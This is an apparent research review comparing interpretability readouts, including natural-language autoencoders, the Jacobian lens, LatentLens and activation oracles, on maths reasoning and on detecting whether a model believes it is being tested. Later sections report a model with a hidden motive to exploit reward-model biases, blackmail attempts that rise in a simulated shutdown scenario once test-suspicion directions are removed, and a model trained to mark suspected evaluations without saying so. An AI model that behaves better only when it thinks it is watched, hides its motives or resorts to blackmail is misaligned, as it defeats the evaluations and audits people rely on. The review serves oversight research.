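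Only one of Gemma's 78 descriptions before a wrong output resembled a chain of thought. The problem was to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order. There are four one-digit primes, so the answer is the number of ways to choose 3 from 4, which is 4. Gemma answered 10. The description included choosing 3 from 5, which gives 10, so Gemma may have counted one prime too many.

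A finding like this would make descriptions valuable, since a list with "10" at the top wouldn't explain the error. But a verbalizer that had recovered only the topic and the output could also have inferred "3 from 5".

Descriptions before correct outputs may look so much better partly because the problems that a model gets wrong are harder, and partly because the graders knew whether the output was right. To test for bias, the researchers had the descriptions before wrong outputs graded again, this time telling the graders that the model had answered correctly. The grade for revealing the correct answer shouldn't have changed, but five problems moved up from Ambiguous to Lax. The graders were therefore biased, though the bias seems too small to explain the whole gap.

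It is also easier to invent a route to a right answer than to a wrong one. Correct outputs are easier to predict, but that doesn't explain the difference either. Among all of Gemma's descriptions that singled out the output, 27% were reasonably coherent when the output was correct, compared with 1 in 26 when it was wrong.

### Looking for the cause of an error

For the easiest problems, only 6% of Gemma's descriptions before wrong outputs hinted at a relevant mistake, and none did so convincingly. Across the 763 wrong outputs in the full dataset, two descriptions convincingly hinted at a relevant mistake.

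One of these problems was to find the smallest n for which 2^n + 1 and 2^n − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that can pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed Carmichael numbers from the description and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, Gemma answered 6.

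The controls weaken this as causal evidence. Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong output alone. Gemma, asked to make up descriptions from the same information, mentioned Carmichael numbers in three out of ten descriptions. The researchers also tried steering on 65 problems that seemed suitable. Vectors made from the right problem's description corrected 11 of them, and vectors made from a randomly chosen other problem's description corrected 10. Apparently, disturbing the state was often sufficient to change the answer, regardless of what the description said.

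### Worse than the average state

The researchers also tested whether the NLAs reconstruct states precisely enough to capture details of a calculation. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and computed the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the FVE. The FVU is the NLA's mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average state. Here they averaged the states over maths problems instead of ordinary text. An FVU above 1 means the NLA does worse than always predicting that average.

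Across different problems, Qwen2.5's NLA failed this test even at the layer it was trained on. The researchers then took one problem, about how many cans of soup you can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each, and varied the price. Across these variants, the FVU was above 1 for all three NLAs.

An NLA can have a high FVE on ordinary text and still fail here, because the states now differ much less from one another. Suppose that a state is a single number and the NLA's reconstruction is always 2 too high:

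| States | Reconstructions | Mean squared error | Mean squared distance from the average | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text: 0 and 20 | 2 and 22 | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Soup at two prices: 9 and 11 | 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Soup, with an NLA that ignores the price | 12 and 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The same error of 2 is negligible on ordinary text but as large as the difference between the two soup problems. The second and third rows show why we can't tell from an FVU above 1 whether the description contains the price. The reconstruction in the second row follows the change in price exactly, despite its constant error, while the one in the third row doesn't follow the change at all.

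Among the real NLAs, Gemma's reconstructions clearly responded to the price, Llama's responded a little, and Qwen2.5's apparently did not.

A commenter on the post asked whether a constant error might explain the poor results across different problems. Removing the average error from Qwen2.5's reconstructions of the easiest problems brought more than three-quarters of them closer to the true state than the baseline was. So its NLA could distinguish different problems to some extent, even though it seemed unaffected by the price of the soup. Any specific number in such a description may therefore be unreliable.

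### Solutions made up from the problem

The NLA might recover the problem and guess the output, then fill in plausible reasoning between them. To see whether reconstruction could rule this out, the researchers took these steps:

1. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a problem and ten examples of descriptions, and asked it to make up a description in the same style. Sonnet had no access to the hidden state.
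2. They repeated this ten times with different examples.
3. They gave each invented description to the NLA's reconstructor and measured how close the result was to the target model's real state.

The best of ten attempts by a writer who had only the problem matched the real description's reconstruction error, so this error doesn't prove that the real description contains anything about the model's reasoning.

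The comparison slightly favours Sonnet, because choosing the best of the ten descriptions requires the real state, and that choice can convey up to 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). A single invented description usually did worse than the verbalizer's, so the verbalizer has some advantage. But part of that advantage may come from wording, since the verbalizer and reconstructor trained together.

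Some evidence suggests that correct intermediate values come from the hidden state, not from the verbalizer solving the problem itself. The real descriptions usually left out most of the problem's mathematical content, and a verbalizer that couldn't recover the problem could hardly have solved it. But the researchers point out that a verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

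An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer evidence of confabulation. When researchers gave it the target's hidden states over the problem text and asked it to show each step of the target's computation, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that ended in the right answer, and it did so just as often when the target had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases the solutions can't describe how the target reached its answer, so the oracle was apparently recovering the problem from the hidden states and solving it itself.

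The researchers had the target write a row of x's before answering and gave the oracle only the states from the x's to the answer, to exclude the states from the problem itself. The oracle's output then scored somewhat better than the NLAs' descriptions, mostly because it was less noisy. For a puzzle about handcuffing an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, it gave a correct formula and the answer, 105.

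In other cases, the oracle wrote a fluent solution to a different problem. One question asked how many teams of at most eight are needed for 128 students (the answer is 16), and the oracle explained that 32 people make four groups of eight. The graders gave this the top mark for coherence because they graded it without using their reasoning mode. A hurried reader could make the same mistake, whereas the NLAs' strings of candidate answers at least look uncertain.

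### Weak verbalizers, or little to find

The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results that don't count against descriptions in general. One is that these NLAs are still weak. If their reconstruction errors are larger than the differences between two versions of a problem, reducing those errors might be enough to make the reasoning appear in the descriptions. The researchers suggest giving the NLA states from several tokens or layers, and paraphrasing descriptions during training to prevent private codes.

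In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, longer training improved reconstruction but made descriptions less likely to name the method behind a maths answer. This gives some reason to doubt that better reconstruction is enough to make descriptions more informative. They had Qwen3-8B answer 4,913 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, without written reasoning. A problem counted as a success if any of five descriptions of the state just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Adding information from earlier positions made little difference to the success rate. They trained their NLAs on web text, though, and training on maths might have rewarded mathematical detail more.

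The other explanation is that open models of this size do little reasoning in one forward pass. If the model is guessing, there is no method to describe. The answer may also be undecided at the layer the NLA reads. Linear probes trained on limited data predicted the first token of Gemma's output about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time. If the answer isn't there yet but a description names it, the verbalizer, which is a copy of Gemma, may have finished the calculation itself.

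Stronger models would make a better test. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, solved 51% of easy competition problems without written reasoning when the prompt repeated the problem.

### Intermediate values through a lens

The researchers did not apply a logit lens or tuned lens to these problems, so there is no direct comparison. A lens would be at a disadvantage on Gemma, which gives each digit its own token. The "14" in the slope problem would take two tokens, so a lens could show only a "1" or a "4". Llama, by contrast, can fit three digits in one token.

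Other work shows that a lens can recover intermediate values from simpler calculations. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B sums such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate value is 9. In 63.6% of the 4,401 sums that the model got right, the intermediate value was the logit lens's top token at some layer between 16 and 27. This figure slightly overstates the lens's success, because in some sums, such as those containing 7 × 1, the intermediate value already appears in the prompt.

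Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which gives the model more positions at which to compute. The filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. In another task, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6).

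To find the intermediate values, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over all examples to remove what the prompts had in common, and combined the scores across positions. The values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the task and model. A language model given the top 50 tokens picked out the values in 82% to 94% of examples. Because it could have been guessing from the kind of task, they also gave it lists without the true values, and found that its success depended on the values being in the list.

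They also tested whether the model uses what is stored at the dots. They took pairs of questions that add a given number to one fact and differ only in the fact, then copied the stored attention data at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the typical rank of the first question's answer in the second question's output rose from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

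The lens also showed where some calculations failed. When DeepSeek added two numerical facts correctly, both numbers appeared at the dots, and then their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. The NLAs' descriptions rarely showed comparable detail about an error.

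But this comparison favours the lens. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with known steps, so they knew which numbers to look for and what each one meant. They also combined many layers and positions, while each NLA description came from one state. Without the dots, the two numbers in the addition task were only weakly visible. A reader can easily interpret a list containing 74, 6 and 80 as an addition, but couldn't tell from "14", "7" and "2" that the model was computing a slope.

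## The Jacobian lens, and a direct comparison on evaluation awareness

Most of the comparisons so far set written descriptions against the logit lens, the oldest and crudest vocabulary projection, so some of the descriptions' apparent advantage may come from a weak baseline. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a stronger baseline, the Jacobian lens. It still outputs a ranked list of single tokens, but its developers tried it on a planned rhyme, a hidden motive and a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which are also among the best-known cases for NLAs.

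### How the Jacobian lens works

Where the logit lens ignores the later layers and the tuned lens learns a correction for them, the Jacobian lens measures what they typically do. Building it for one layer takes three steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and choose a token position.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number of the hidden state h at that position would change each number of the final layer's state, both there and at every later position. Mathematicians call a table of such sensitivities a Jacobian.
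3. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts similar to the model's main training data.

The result is one square matrix J for the layer, and the readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J left the state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a state generally makes the model say from its effect in a particular text. A state that represents a spider pushes the model towards "8" in a question about legs, and might push it towards "web" or "crawled" in a story. Averaging partly cancels these specific effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider" sooner or later.

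The Jacobian lens counts later positions, so it can also show information that doesn't affect the next token, such as the user being a nurse. It can rank "nurse" highly if the state makes the model more likely to mention nurses later. The tuned lens isn't trained to capture such information.

Training the tuned lens to match the model's outputs can teach it shortcuts. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the developers found that it tended to show the answer instead of the step, and they consider it less useful than even the logit lens for seeing such steps. J contains only measured effects of the state on the output. But because it summarises the later layers, a little of what those layers would compute from the state can appear in the readout, as happens on a larger scale with Patchscopes.

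### Where it works, compared with the logit lens

The developers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists were mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, they contained words for concepts that the model seemed to be working with, and the same word often stayed near the top from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the lists switched to predictions of the next token.

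One prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lists showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, they showed the rest of "crookedly".

The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, only the Jacobian lens gives readable content, although its developers say the logit lens captures much of the same structure less reliably. The improvement therefore matters most in the middle of the model, where Karvonen and colleagues' oracles usually read hidden states.

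The Jacobian lens doesn't help in the first third of the layers. Its developers leave open whether the early states contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Patchscopes suggests that the lens may be missing something, because Vicuna 13B described Diana from a state at layer 6 of 40. The results come from different models, but a verbalizer still seems to have the advantage for names in early layers.

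### A spider that nobody mentions

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. At middle layers, the lens's top tokens for Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anyone reading the prompt would also think of a spider, so the developers tested whether the model was using this step:

1. They measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant".
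2. They exchanged the two amounts at every token position and left the rest of the state alone.
3. They let the model finish. Its answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, this exchange produced the matching new answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Leakage could explain this result if the direction for "spider" already partly encoded "8". The developers therefore also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the animal directions took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer directions, which suggests that the model represented the animal before it computed the number of legs.

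In longer calculations, the intermediate values can appear in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top entry in Opus 4.5's list was 21 at first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. The NLAs tested on competition problems rarely revealed such a sequence. However, those models were much smaller, their problems were harder, and the developers knew which three numbers to look for in the Opus 4.5 example.

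### The rhyme and the hidden motive again

NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 planned the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. The Jacobian lens also suggested planning in a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night." Its list at the start of the second line contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

When the developers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was writing towards the new ending. Changing a planned rhyme evidently doesn't require editing a paragraph, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to do with the NLA. Their edit produced "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The two edits aren't directly comparable, because the lens result is a single couplet and the swap covered every token position, whereas the NLA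 edit changed only one position.

The developers also examined a model with a hidden motive to exploit supposed biases of reward models, like the one in the NLA audit. They read the states at the start of its responses to requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" and one for a banana bread recipe. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the motive, and the logit lens showed neither on the same states of the misaligned model.

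This is a clear gain over the logit lens from a better projection alone, but it is still less than auditors got from the NLA. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and the developers already knew that those two mattered. The agents with an NLA had to discover the motive themselves, and they could read sentences that connected the chocolate in a recipe to known biases of reward models.

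### What the lens still leaves out

The developers suspect that the model organises concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" in ways that a list can't show. They also couldn't make sense of some lists. An idea such as prompt injection appears as two separate tokens, which the reader has to connect.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. The developers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered correctly, and numbers appeared in the lens's list. The hidden states must have carried information about line length both times, but only the question led the model to represent it in a form the lens can read.

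The lens's developers estimate that the part of a hidden state its directions describe never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The rest includes much grammatical and bookkeeping information. An NLA is rewarded for reconstructing the whole vector, so most of its reward comes from content that the Jacobian lens leaves out. This may be one reason NLA descriptions contain so much about genre, format and the last token of the text.

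In principle, a verbalizer could therefore report a line length that no list shows. But the soup-price experiment gives little reason to expect this from current NLAs, which often failed to reconstruct small numerical differences.

The Jacobian lens also needs far less compute. Once J has been computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, while an NLA generates a full description. The lens's developers consider the two kinds of tool complementary, because free text can express relations but brings a greater risk of confabulation. They worked mainly with large commercial models and leave open whether smaller ones represent concepts the same way.

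### LatentLens: phrases without a writer

A description doesn't have to come from a language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe a hidden state with phrases that people have already written:

1. They run a language model on about three million image captions and save its hidden states for the words at eight layers.
2. They compare a new hidden state with the saved ones, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
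3. They return the captions that contain the closest matches, with the matching word marked.

For the state at an image patch showing part of a church tower, one result was "large tower with **clocks**". The method retrieves existing captions instead of generating text, so it can't invent a fluent sentence. But each caption describes a different image, so the words around the match may be wrong for the new one. For example, the closest caption may mention gold clocks when the clocks in the new image are white.

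Krojer and colleagues tested the method on vision-language models. These turn patches of an image into vectors, called visual tokens, which a language model then processes alongside words. GPT-5 saw each image with the patch outlined and judged whether any of five suggested words fitted it. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, the share of visual tokens with a fitting word was:

| Readout | What it compares the state with | Share with a fitting word |
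|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The output matrix | 24% |
| EmbeddingLens | The vectors with which words enter the model | 32% |
| LatentLens | Saved states of words in captions | 68% |

The judge saw only the matching words, not the phrases around them, because the phrases sometimes distracted it and single words made the comparison fairer. Seeing the phrases therefore can't explain the rise from 24% to 68%. Most of the rise probably comes from better reference vectors, which include states from the middle layers as well as the later ones. Some may come from showing whole words, since LatentLens can join three tokens into "belfry" while the logit lens shows fragments.

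LatentLens's gain over the logit lens depends on the layer. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens gave fitting words for less than a quarter of visual tokens in the lower layers. Near the top, it reached 60% to 80% in the models built on OLMo, an open language model. LatentLens stayed mostly between 60% and 85% across the layers. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

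An image of written text shows one reason for the difference. At the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "potato", the model's likely next word. The logit lens may have decoded the state correctly without identifying what was in the picture.

All these results concern images, where a judge can see what a patch contains and the captions describe similar scenes. Neither is true of hidden states from a conversation. The collection could reveal that a model suspects a test only if it included sentences in which the model represents that suspicion. The results also varied between ready-made models, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two models with more than 30 billion parameters.

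### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually check whether a model has recognised a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

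Evaluation awareness is a good topic for comparing the two kinds of readout. A list can express the idea in single words such as "test" or "fake", and a sentence can add that the model itself suspects it is being tested.

The Jacobian lens's developers used it to read Sonnet 4.5's hidden states in a simulated office, where the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's word lists early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The developers then removed the lens's directions for these words and similar ones, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

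The remarks became less frequent partly because removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word. The blackmail is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that the listed words marked something that affected the model's behaviour, although in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds.

### What the NLA measurements show

For a similar blackmail test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is more explicit than "fake" and "fictional" because it includes the scenario's supposed purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured how often such statements appeared in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities.

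They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each, and had another model flag any that referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as aware if it had at least one flagged description. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

In 10 of the 16 evaluations, the method counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

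The 5% threshold is very low. If flagged descriptions occurred independently, a 4% rate per transcript would mean only about one description in 1,200 was flagged. With just 50 transcripts, the true rate for ordinary programming sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the grader accepted a description that said the text was consistent with the benchmark's format. On a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions, it accepted one that mentioned "MMLU-style question conventions". Such descriptions show that something recognised the format, but not that the model had concluded it was being tested.

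NLA descriptions often mention format, and anyone who knows MMLU can recognize its questions by their format. A text-only baseline that wrote the same kind of description from the transcript would probably mention many of the same benchmarks. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts raise the same doubt, because both were conversations about designing evaluations and the NLA may have just reported the topic.

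Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't observe what the model believes, so they changed conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the NLA measurements moved in the expected direction.

One change made the prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Across 11 evaluations, evaluation awareness was lower or unchanged, although several differences were within the noise. This fits the paper's interpretation, but the edits also removed the exam format, so a text-only baseline would probably respond the same way.

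For the other change, they edited the hidden states. They took the difference between the states for a prompt saying that the model was being tested and those for a matched prompt, then added or subtracted this vector. Adding the vector raised NLA-measured awareness in all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered awareness. This held even for MMLU and GPQA, where the model never mentioned a test.

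The text alone doesn't explain this result, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described what they inserted. Subtracting the vector is more informative because it suggests that the original mentions of testing depended on something in the states that also distinguishes the two prompts.

The NLA also missed awareness that the model had expressed in writing, flagging fewer transcripts in the blackmail evaluation than the number in which the model wrote about being tested. Sampling only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long could explain much of this, but even descriptions of tokens next to a written remark didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

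### A model that marks its answers

Because ground truth was missing, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to provide a label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models called X100 that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model on examples edited to keep the sign but remove any reasoning about it or about tests. In most experiments, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it was an X100.

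How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. When the model was told that it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

Without such a statement, the sign mostly follows the exam format. It appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU questions. It was more common on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that it was answering a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). The sign is therefore much better at detecting prompts that look like test questions than the kind of suspicion that matters in a blackmail scenario.

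Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from hidden states before it appeared. They built every readout on the original Qwen, so none could learn what the sign meant:

- **Linear probes:** ten directions, some from contrasting prompts about testing and deployment, others from reasoning that did or didn't mention a test.
- **Jacobian lens:** 22 scores based on the probability that the lens gave to words about evaluation, deployment or unrelated subjects, averaged over layers 24 to 58.
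- **Activation oracles:** answers to the question of whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment.

The best position was just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUC at that position for four datasets. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildChat contains real conversations with users, BBH contains reasoning problems, and researchers use the other two to study evaluation awareness.

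| Readout | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, from reasoning about tests | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Probe from contrasting prompts (TH-16) | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Jacobian lens, best word list | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Jacobian lens, Anthropic readout | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
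| Activation oracle, best version | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| Same question and states, no oracle training | 0.431 | 0.196 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.362 |

No method did better than chance on all four datasets. The BBH results are weak evidence about evaluation awareness, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any readout in the table. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the best lens score, 0.562 for the best oracle and 0.527 for the best probe.

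Even these figures are probably too high, because they come from the best of many versions. Later positions didn't help much. The best probe had a median of 0.641 at the start of the reasoning, and deeper into the reasoning the probes fell close to chance on WildChat and Triggers. Scores from within the answer are tentative, because each answer drops out once the sign appears.

The Jacobian lens had the highest median, but its lead was small. On WildChat it scored only slightly higher than the best probe, and on EvalAwareBench the oracle scored slightly higher than the lens. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The oracle's score was the difference between its scores for "evaluation" and "deployment". Both methods were therefore comparing single words, so this was hardly a test of words against sentences.

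The last row of the table suggests that training corrected the direction of the oracle's answers more than it improved its reading of the states. An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. With its answers reversed, the untrained model would score 0.57, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.49, about the same as the trained oracle, although a researcher without labels wouldn't know to reverse them. Donnelly and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separately choosing the best untrained version, which had a median of 0.580.

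### Why the two results can both be right

The NLA measurements look encouraging and the marker results look poor, but the two studies tested different things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with ordinary use, so recognising a benchmark's format was enough to separate many of the transcripts. Donnelly and colleagues calculated each AUC within one dataset, where the prompts have much more in common and a readout that only identified the dataset would be useless. MMLU, where the format is most obvious, couldn't provide a test because the sign appeared almost every time.

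Donnelly and colleagues' steering results also weaken the NLA steering evidence. Adding the TH-16 direction to the hidden states raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.2%. But as a probe, the same direction did no better than chance on three of the four datasets in the table. A measure can therefore respond to steering along a direction even if that direction is a poor measure of how the model's recognition naturally varies between prompts.

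The poor scores may also reflect how the marker model works. Its training discouraged it from putting into words that it recognised a test question, and producing § may have become automatic. If so, the hidden states could contain the recognition in a form that neither the lens nor the oracle reads, much as Sonnet 4.5 could break its lines correctly while the Jacobian lens showed no numbers. The strict Taboo models, which training had made better at refusing, were also much harder to read than the cooperative ones.

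Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their study doesn't show whether a longer description would have done better. Someone could find out by training an NLA on the original Qwen and counting, within each dataset, how often its descriptions of the same position mention a test. The same Qwen should also write descriptions from the prompts alone, since on BBH a single word of the prompt was enough.
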